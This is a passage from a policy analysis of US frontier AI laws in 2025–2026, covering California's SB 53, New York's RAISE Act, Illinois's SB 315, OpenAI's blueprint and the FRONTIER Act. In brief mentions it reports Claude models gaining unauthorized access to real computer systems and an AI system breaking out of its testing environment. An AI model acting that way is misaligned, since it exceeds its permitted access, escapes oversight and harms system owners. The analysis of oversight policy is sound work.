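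A shared source is more likely. The bill's sponsors matched each of its main duties to a passage in the experts' report, and Wiener told a committee that he had incorporated parts of the report, according to a CalMatters transcript. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report had given him a green light. The idea of a mandatory published framework also predated both texts, appearing in the final version of SB 1047 and in the RAISE Act, which both chambers of New York's legislature had passed in June.

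### Anthropic's proposal and SB 53 compared

The table sets Anthropic's July 2025 outline beside the law Newsom signed, using the statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | Anthropic, July 7, 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Largest developers; example cutoffs of $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in R&D or capital spending | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
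| Safety framework | How the developer assesses and reduces risks, including weapons and misaligned autonomous models | Ten required topics, including cybersecurity, internal use and governance |
| Publication | Public, with redactions; company certifies its own compliance | Public, with redactions explained; yearly review; changes justified within 30 days |
| Report on each model | System card (a summary of tests and safeguards) at release | Transparency report at release; a system card counts |
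| False statements | Illegal to lie about following the framework | Illegal to mislead about that or about catastrophic risk, unless in good faith and reasonable |
| Whistleblowers | Existing protections would cover reports of such lies | New protections for staff who handle critical safety risks; anonymous internal channel |
| Risks from models used only inside the company | Not addressed | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
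| Incident reports | Not proposed | Within 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | No amount given | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Independent audits | Not proposed | Not required; company must describe its use of outside assessors |

SB 53 includes nearly everything Anthropic asked for, except the self-certification. It also imposes several duties Anthropic did not propose, most importantly incident reports and summaries of internal risks. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's outline omitted security measures such as protecting model weights, which were in all the other frameworks CSIS compared.

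Anthropic's proposal would have covered more companies than SB 53 does. Under its example cutoffs, a start-up that spent $1 billion a year on research would have had to publish a framework even if it had no customers. SB 53 bases its cutoff only on revenue, so the same start-up would not have to publish one, however powerful its model. It would still have to report incidents, but the state could not fine it for failing to do so, because the law's civil penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

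Two changes made after July 8 look like Anthropic's work, or at least its ideas. The first is the revenue test. Wiener's July 8 text had only a compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a July 16 hearing, added a revenue threshold of $100 million, the figure Anthropic had suggested nine days earlier. This did not come from the experts' report, which advised against thresholds based on developer size. However, $100 million was already a familiar number because SB 1047 had used it for training costs.

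The second change is the ban on lying about compliance. The July 8 text prohibited misleading statements about catastrophic risk but did not specifically mention statements about whether a company was following its own framework. The final law does, and Anthropic had made that clause the center of its enforcement plan. Both changes are moderate evidence of influence.

The $100 million figure lasted less than two months before the legislature raised it to $500 million. The following June, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for federal law that followed the statute in using $500 million.

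### The September amendments

In September, a second analysis from the privacy committee, also titled *SB 53* (2025), listed how legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed the independent audits added in July, which were to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The attorney general could no longer update the definition of a covered developer, and the Department of Technology would instead recommend updates to the legislature. Several kinds of incident now counted only if they injured or killed someone. Legislators broadened the bill in one way, by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 casualties to more than 50.

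Anthropic endorsed this narrower version. It was the first large AI company to support the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and other labs already followed, and repeated Amodei's June warning that competition could erode voluntary policies.

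The committee's September analysis lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as neither supporters nor opponents. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta, joined CalChamber and TechNet in opposing the bill unless Wiener amended it further. The groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected that the bill exempted small developers of dangerous models, the same objection Newsom had made to SB 1047. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million had widened that exemption, so these groups were not the ones who wanted the change.

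OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, suggesting that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The letter did not ask him to support or veto SB 53 by name. Wiener did not adopt the proposal, but OpenAI may have helped introduce the idea behind a much narrower clause in the final law, which was not in the July text. The clause lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. A voluntary testing agreement wouldn't qualify.

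Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

### How the RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

New York's legislature passed its bill three months before California's passed SB 53. The version it passed was tougher than California's, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Earlier versions also prohibited developers from releasing high-risk models, required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. One version covered cheap models produced by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 prompted that clause.

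Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill, whose sponsor, Alex Bores, later became a target of industry-funded campaign spending. She signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would later pass agreed changes, a common arrangement in New York called a chapter amendment. The amended act uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The amendments lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on risky releases, the audits, the whistleblower protections and the distillation clause. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

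The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) blames the loss of the audits on months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which the final SB 53 became a benchmark and other states' bills moved toward it. These explanations are compatible, because once California had a law that a major lab had endorsed, companies could ask Hochul for the same terms, and she could agree without looking weaker on AI than Newsom. If so, the people who narrowed SB 53 in September 2025 also determined much of New York's law.

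### The liability contest in Illinois

SB 53 created no new liability for harms caused by AI, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. A person injured with the help of an AI model could still sue the developer for negligence. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited such lawsuits for the worst disasters.

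According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, Fortune, 2026), the bill applied where a frontier model caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer that had published a safety plan would not be liable unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

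Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose a developer skipped a routine biological-weapons test because a launch was running late, and terrorists then used the model to make a pathogen. The victims' families might well be able to prove negligence, but to overcome the shield they would have to show that people at the company knew how dangerous the model might be and released it anyway. The cutoff also gave developers more protection in larger disasters, since a careless developer could face ordinary lawsuits over a disaster with 99 victims but would be shielded if there were 100.

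The public would have gotten very little in return, because the bill required a safety plan but had no means of enforcing it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible".

OpenAI said SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. There is a reasonable case for some limit on liability, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt a developer and insurers may refuse to cover it. But the federal law that limits liability for nuclear accidents also makes reactor operators pay into a fund for victims, and the Illinois bill, as Fortune described it, had no similar provision.

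Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was consistent with its position on SB 1047, when it had wanted to rely mainly on the fear of lawsuits to make developers careful. It supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and made them liable if their models seriously harmed children. Anthropic's opposition probably did not defeat SB 3444. The experts who spoke to Fortune already expected the bill to fail, since Illinois had been stricter on AI than most states.

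The legislature moved ahead with a third bill, SB 315, which both companies supported. The Senate passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0 on May 27, according to anintent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits* (2026). OpenAI thus went from backing near-immunity in April to backing compulsory audits in May, and in June it opposed blanket safe harbors. OpenAI could argue that SB 3444 was not a blanket safe harbor, because it required a safety plan and excluded reckless conduct. That is technically true, but a condition that nobody can enforce does little to limit the protection. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI asked for protection from liability, saw that it would not get it, and settled on a position that more legislators could accept.

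### What SB 315 requires

Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the California and New York laws. It requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents. The normal deadline for those reports is 15 days according to CSIS, but 72 hours according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. The law also strengthens internal whistleblower procedures and stops cities and counties from regulating AI.

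The Illinois law's main addition is that developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). No other state requires this. Safety experts told WIRED that the law would be the country's leading check on the big AI companies (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

The auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. An audit can still catch a company that claims to have run tests it never ran, which neither California nor New York has a reliable way of discovering. Auditors also have legal duties and could face penalties, which CSIS worries will discourage the small research groups that do most independent testing.

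The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later, so Congress could still preempt them before any take place.

At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Two of the largest companies the law regulates had supported it, while trade groups had fought it.

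### Did the labs set the limits?

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's 2025 proposal, and found that the provisions closest to industry practice passed. The provisions dropped from the bills support this finding. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, but no current bill in the comparison does. New York dropped its ban on releasing high-risk models, and both California and New York dropped audit requirements.

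The finding rests on only six bills, and only one of them, SB 1047, has failed. When CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026, Massachusetts was still considering a bill much like SB 53, and Michigan was considering a stricter one with mandatory audits. Illinois also fits the finding less well, because its law goes beyond what companies were doing voluntarily and no House member voted against it.

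One common interpretation of this record is that the labs defined responsible behavior as whatever they already did, and legislators made that the most the law could require. Another is that legislators took promises that companies could break at will and made them enforceable.

SB 53 itself offers good evidence for the second interpretation. In the statute's findings, the legislature said that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". The legislature also went further than Anthropic, the one lab that had published a detailed proposal, by adding incident reports, confidential risk summaries and stronger protection for employees, so Anthropic's proposal did not set the upper limit on what the law required.

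The ceiling interpretation better explains the amendments. Legislators repeatedly started with requirements stronger than industry practice and ended close to it, and the California committee said it was responding to opponents. But most of the recorded opposition came from trade associations. Anthropic had no known part in removing California's audits, although its own proposal had not included them. The labs benefited from the trade groups' work whether or not they asked for it, and could endorse the amended bills without publicly attacking the stronger versions.

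OpenAI has since tried to make these laws the most that other states require. In July 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), named three essential elements in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*: published frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He wanted other states to pass matching laws on these points, and warned of "policy creep" if they added more. This was a large concession, because the company had told Wiener in 2024 that states should leave frontier safety to Congress. The list is also longer than it would have been a year earlier. In September 2025 California had taken audits out of its bill, but OpenAI called them essential after Illinois passed them, so its proposed limit has been a weak one so far.

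On balance, the labs supplied the basic design, and trade groups and cautious governors kept the laws close to it. Without lab proposals in 2025, California would probably still have passed a law requiring published frameworks, since it had the experts' report and a determined sponsor. Anthropic's endorsement may have made Newsom's signature more likely, but he had commissioned the report the bill was based on and would have found a second veto hard to explain. The frameworks the labs had been publishing since 2023 may matter more. Without them, legislators would have had no working example to copy and would have had to choose between writing technical standards themselves and doing nothing.

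### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Using estimates by Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations as of May 2026: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. That list is probably too short, because labs rarely disclose their training compute and the law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Anthropic had no model on the list but still treated itself as covered.

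In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and explains how the company protects its model weights.

Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which it said could go beyond what the law required. California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework the law requires it to publish, but not for breaking a voluntary policy alone, although the state could act if the company made misleading statements about how it managed catastrophic risks. The law therefore enforces the promises a company chooses to put in its framework, and cautious company lawyers will want to promise less there. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

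The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could receive one, though a company could be fined more than once. The state's capacity to investigate is also limited. California's Department of Justice expected an earlier version of the bill to require eight staff, at a total cost of about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without extra money.

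California's first reports on the law were not yet due in early December 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual summaries of incident reports on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. These summaries will be anonymized, and the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. The state is not known to have fined anyone under the law, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that is because companies are complying or because nobody is checking.

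In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, though SB 53 probably did not require it to. Under the final text, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 version, before the September amendments, also counted damage to property, which might have covered a break-in that harmed a company's systems. Another lab could probably have kept similar incidents secret legally.

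## OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint and the FRONTIER Act

The defeats of 2025 showed that Congress was unlikely to preempt state AI laws without passing a federal rule in exchange. OpenAI proposed such a rule in the first week of June 2026. The same week, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. In July, the two representatives turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The act has a lot in common with OpenAI's blueprint, but most of what they share was already in state law, and Obernolte and Trahan had been negotiating for months before OpenAI published its plan.

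### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress turn the state frontier laws into a national one, that CAISI become the government's main office for evaluating frontier models, and that agencies across the government prepare for the attacks and accidents that testing fails to prevent.

The first part relies on what OpenAI calls reverse federalism. States pass laws first and copy one another until the laws largely agree. Congress then adopts the common terms for the whole country and bars the states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI thought the states had already reached that level of agreement, and cited California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of a "meaningful consensus".

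OpenAI also wanted the federal law to require annual independent audits, which were not part of the consensus. Only Illinois's bill required them. The state's legislature had passed it six days before the date on OpenAI's document, and the governor had not yet signed it. On audits, OpenAI was asking Congress to follow the strictest state, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted a federal law only to weaken the state ones.

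OpenAI's list of federal duties also included security for model weights, protection for whistleblowers, and penalties for companies that break the rules. Developers would have to test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and also test for loss of control and for progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI called recursive self-improvement "potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade" and acknowledged that policymakers had no reliable way to measure it.

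In return, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". Because this wording defines preemption by the kind of risk rather than the kind of rule, a state ban on releasing very dangerous models would be preempted even if the federal law contained no such ban. States could still legislate on children's safety, electricity, the environment and AI education. OpenAI described the three state laws as a foundation for federal rules, not the endpoint, but after preemption only Congress could add rules on frontier safety risks.

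The third part called for tighter export controls on chips, more spending on defenses against cyber and biological attacks, and a ban on federal agencies using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. It also asked for "legal certainty" that labs could share safety information with one another.

### A mandatory test without a pass mark

The blueprint's most important new proposal was a federal evaluation of the most capable models. It would work as follows:

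1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and gives it money, special hiring powers, classified computers and help from the national security agencies.
2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, Congress requires developers to submit their most capable models before public release. The rules specify when an updated version needs another evaluation.
3. CAISI tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and assesses the risk of the system as people would actually use it.
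4. CAISI recommends changes. It has no power to approve or block the release.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes CAISI's findings along with its own response.
6. If CAISI misses a deadline set in the law, even because it lacks staff or equipment, the developer can release the model without penalty.

OpenAI did not suggest a deadline or a threshold for coverage, or say who would decide when CAISI was ready.

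Under these rules a company could release a model that CAISI had found dangerous, as long as it published the finding. Publication would still have some force, because customers might stay away, and after a disaster the victims' lawyers could show a jury that the government had warned the company. But the requirement has the same weakness as Anthropic's 2024 liability plan, since the penalty comes only after the disaster.

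The deadline creates a separate problem because CAISI might not finish testing in time. Suppose the law allowed 60 days and CAISI could evaluate two models at a time. If four companies submitted models in the same week, two could go on sale untested without anyone breaking the law. A company could also make a missed deadline more likely by answering CAISI's questions slowly, unless the law paused the deadline while CAISI waited.

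Still, without a deadline, an underfunded agency could hold up an entire industry, and a future administration could delay a company it disliked without giving a reason. Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that it was hard to argue against a test that had a time limit and did not by itself stop a release. He thought that if the results were alarming enough, the government would act even without explicit authority, and the labs would cooperate.

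This was OpenAI's third position on testing in three years. It had wanted tests tied to a license in 2023 and voluntary tests in 2025. It now wanted testing to be mandatory, but without a pass-or-fail standard.

### The criticisms

On June 18, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology published the most detailed critique, a markup with the same title as the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) considered OpenAI's motives already well covered and asked what it would take to make the plan work.

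Khan's main worry was that state laws would be preempted before the federal system could function. Congress can preempt state laws in a sentence, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests, the standards and a supply of qualified assessors. OpenAI had partly anticipated this, since it wanted preemption only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But a framework could be "in place" when the president signs it or when CAISI is able to carry it out, which could be years later.

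Khan found that the proposed "mandatory" evaluation was closer to "advisory" and would be least binding when CAISI was busiest. A missed deadline could instead trigger a limited extension. OpenAI's position on liability was similarly weak because it opposed "blanket safe harbors" without saying how careful a developer had to be, who could sue, or whether following the federal rules would count as a defense.

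Several of Khan's other points were about the labs' influence over the new system. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the labs, using their data. Whoever designs such a measure largely decides what counts as dangerous, and Khan thought this would give companies more lasting influence than the statute itself. Developers would also choose and pay their own auditors. Khan suggested that government employees could do the assessments instead, since there are only about five frontier labs. That might be quicker than creating an industry of certified assessors, and it would avoid the conflict of interest. Khan also read OpenAI's request for legal certainty as a request for an antitrust safe harbor. Companies have long had one for sharing narrow technical facts about cyberattacks, but labs that discuss how and when to release models could end up competing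 less.

Writing the definitions would also take time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan noted that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. This comparison supports putting a definition in the statute, as the state laws do, but it is a weaker argument against reporting duties in general.

Mowshowitz liked the blueprint more than he had expected to and called it a serious starting point. He had five concerns about the bargain it offered:

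- Fines in the millions of dollars would not change the behavior of companies this large, so the government needed a way to force compliance.
- The administration might not enforce the law, or might enforce it selectively.
- The state laws were already compromises, and Congress would probably weaken them further.
- If Congress preempted everything to do with frontier risk and never legislated again, states could pass bad AI laws but not the ones that mattered most.
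- People might conclude that the problem was solved.

The fourth concern was probably the most serious. Congress had passed no frontier law in three years of trying, while states had passed three in less than a year. Mowshowitz would trade state rules on frameworks and audits for federal rules on the same subjects, but he would not give up all future state rules on catastrophic risk. He reported that Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, was similarly wary.

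### The executive order and the Fable 5 episode

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up its own testing program. It asks developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Obernolte and Trahan's Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), a specialist in electronic spying and codebreaking, leads the program, which tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

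Trump most likely signed the order on June 2. Khan gives that date in one place but elsewhere says the order came a day before the blueprint, whose cover is dated June 2. OpenAI probably released the blueprint a day after the cover date, since its announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), is dated June 3.

OpenAI praised the order, but its own plan differed in nearly every respect. A civilian office would run compulsory tests covering biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking, and the developer would publish the results. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought the choice of agency mattered a great deal, because outsiders can see whether a civilian office that tests mostly in the open is starting to act like a licensing authority. They can't see this in a classified program, where a voluntary review could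 gradually become a permit that companies don't dare go without.

Within two weeks the government did something close to that by other means. On June 12, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the administration used its export-control powers to prohibit Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, objected that officials had improvised the decision, using legal powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no chance to respond. He took no position on whether the decision was wise.

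The episode weakened OpenAI's case for an evaluator that could not block models, because the federal government had just shown that it would block one if it was worried enough. Congress therefore had to decide whether to write rules for blocking models or let administrations use whatever powers they could find.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft on June 4. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and, according to Bullock, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that she came to support such a bill because of the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April.

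The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes a bill with provisions ranging from AI lessons in schools to data center cooling. Its frontier rules would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to CAISI, and hire an independent verification organization, which is a private auditor licensed by CAISI. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the bill would require two audits a year, compared with one in Illinois.

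The draft would make CAISI permanent, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI's budget at the time was $15 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. CAISI would still write voluntary standards and evaluate models, but the draft would not require companies to submit models before release.

Bullock thought the draft was the best federal proposal so far, mainly because it would let a federal agency write detailed regulations. A company can comply with California's law by publishing a vague framework, as he thought xAI had done. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but has no agency to define competence, so auditors may compete to give companies the least trouble. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for companies' frameworks and revoke bad auditors' licenses.

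Bullock still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. The clause would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. No federal statute had used that phrase before, but he expected courts to consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court had done in the 2012 slaughterhouse case. If they did, the clause would also block parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state rules for children's chatbots that companies can follow only by changing how they train a model. It would also block any new laws of this kind that states might pass during those three years as the risks grew.

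Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock also quoted a commission of House Democrats as saying the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

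### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925. It dropped the draft's sections on schools, jobs and research and rewrote the frontier rules. The table compares the bill with the draft and the blueprint. The entries for the bill come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

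| Provision | OpenAI's blueprint | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The "most capable" models; no figures | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
| Audits | Yearly compliance audit; periodic assessments by CAISI-certified groups | Auditors licensed by CAISI, twice a year | Yearly compliance audit; licensed assessors for the biggest companies, reporting at least every six months |
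| Incident reports | Required for deployed models; no deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| CAISI's role | Mandatory evaluation before release; certifies assessors | Licenses auditors, receives reports, writes voluntary standards; $100 million a year | None; a new under secretary of commerce runs the system |
| Blocking authority | None | None | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
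| Preemption | State laws on the same frontier risks | State laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | State rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk; no end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protected when reporting severe risks | Protected when reporting violations of federal AI law | No provision |

The act sorts companies into three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and must report safety incidents. A developer is "large" if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years. Large developers must also publish a framework and undergo audits. For "very large" developers, the spending threshold is $10 billion and the revenue threshold is $5 billion. Companies that spend heavily on research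 but sell little are less likely to fall outside these tests than outside California's revenue test.

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could adjust the law for more efficient algorithms.

The federal bill would require developers to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt, which California does not, so it would probably have covered break-ins like those Anthropic disclosed that summer. Its fines of up to $1 million a day could reach $365 million in a year, which partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint about small penalties.

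For the largest companies, a licensed assessor would judge whether the safety measures were good enough, not only whether the company had followed its own framework. The standard, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, is vague enough that an optimistic assessor could approve almost anything by assuming large benefits. A company would have to respond to an assessor's recommendations in writing, but the bill has no penalty for rejecting them. The Commerce Department might be able to make some of them compulsory by regulation. Assessors would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed, which makes qualified firms more willing to do the work but removes a reason to be careful.

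### The emergency power

The biggest addition would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor who found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. A company could challenge a final order in federal court but generally not a provisional one, so the government could keep a model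 off the market for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison.

The same section would bar all federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been the law in June, and the administration had relied on that ground, it would have had to give Anthropic a hearing instead of using export controls. But officials could avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as a cyber risk too small to count as catastrophic.

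OpenAI had written that developers should remain responsible for decisions about releasing their models. The emergency power departs from that principle. It is still much narrower than the 2023 licensing proposals, because companies could release models freely unless the government showed that one was an imminent danger.

### The narrower preemption clause

The act would preempt state rules in the three areas it regulates: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. A state could probably still require developers to take reasonable care or to be able to shut a model down, because neither requirement falls within those areas. The preemption clause also preserves laws on children's safety and laws that apply to everyone, which should protect ordinary negligence suits. OpenAI's wording and the June draft would both have preempted more. Bullock and Mowshowitz had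 each argued for this kind of trade, in which states give up only the types of rule that Congress replaces.

The bill's wording was still unclear. It barred states from enforcing laws that imposed "new substantive obligations" on developers. Trahan's summary said this was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a court might decide that an obligation in force since January 2026 was not new.

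The bill as introduced would also have created the gap that Khan had warned about. Preemption would have taken effect as soon as the president signed the bill, but developers would have had a year before they had to publish a framework under federal law. During that year, California might have been unable to enforce its own framework requirement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption clause and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Bullock had reported that Trahan's office might be willing to strengthen the draft's weak whistleblower protections, but the new bill left them out.

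### Whether OpenAI influenced the bill

The blueprint could not have significantly shaped the June draft, which was 269 pages long and came out only two days later. The known sources of the draft's main provisions are also older than the blueprint. According to Bullock, some of its transparency rules copy SB 53 almost word for word. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the section on CAISI comes from the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a years-old bipartisan bill. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the same three state laws that OpenAI had named.

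OpenAI may instead have written its blueprint to fit the bill it expected, since lobbyists usually hear about a bill that has been under negotiation for months. Altman was also in Washington that week to meet the House leaders of both parties, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries. No published evidence shows that OpenAI had seen the draft, but the possibility is another reason not to treat the resemblance as a sign of the company's power.

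OpenAI might have had some effect earlier, through its general position rather than the blueprint. It endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act in its 2024 letter against SB 1047, and it supported Illinois's audits in May. A leading lab's acceptance of audits may have made it easier for Republicans to vote for them.

The seven weeks between the draft and the bill are a better test of OpenAI's influence, because the sponsors had its plan by then. Most of the important changes went against that plan. The sponsors removed CAISI, left out whistleblower provisions, gave the commerce secretary a blocking power and narrowed preemption. They still did not add a mandatory government test before release. The bill's tiers fit OpenAI's wish to spare small developers, but so did those in nearly every frontier bill since 2023, and the $1 billion spending figure had already appeared in Anthropic's 2025 proposal.

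Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the bill, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, had criticized the draft but praised the new version's narrower preemption and stronger audits in an endorsement that Capitol Releases reproduced. The sponsors did not mention OpenAI, which proves little about its influence, but the changes match what the critics had asked for.

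Events probably influenced the bill more than any document did. Trahan cited Mythos, the emergency power appeared after the Fable 5 episode, and Representative Erin Houchin justified the bill by pointing to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The House would very likely have had much the same bill in July without the blueprint.

### From September to the midterms

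LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only one action on the bill as of September 9, its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Neither committee had held a markup, and the bill had not received a floor vote by mid-September.

On September 9 OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) said that several serious proposals were taking shape and that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but it did not name a specific proposal. If OpenAI had endorsed H.R. 9925, it would have shown the sponsors which provisions it could accept, including the emergency power. Its general call for action put much less pressure on Congress and did not commit the company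 to anything specific.

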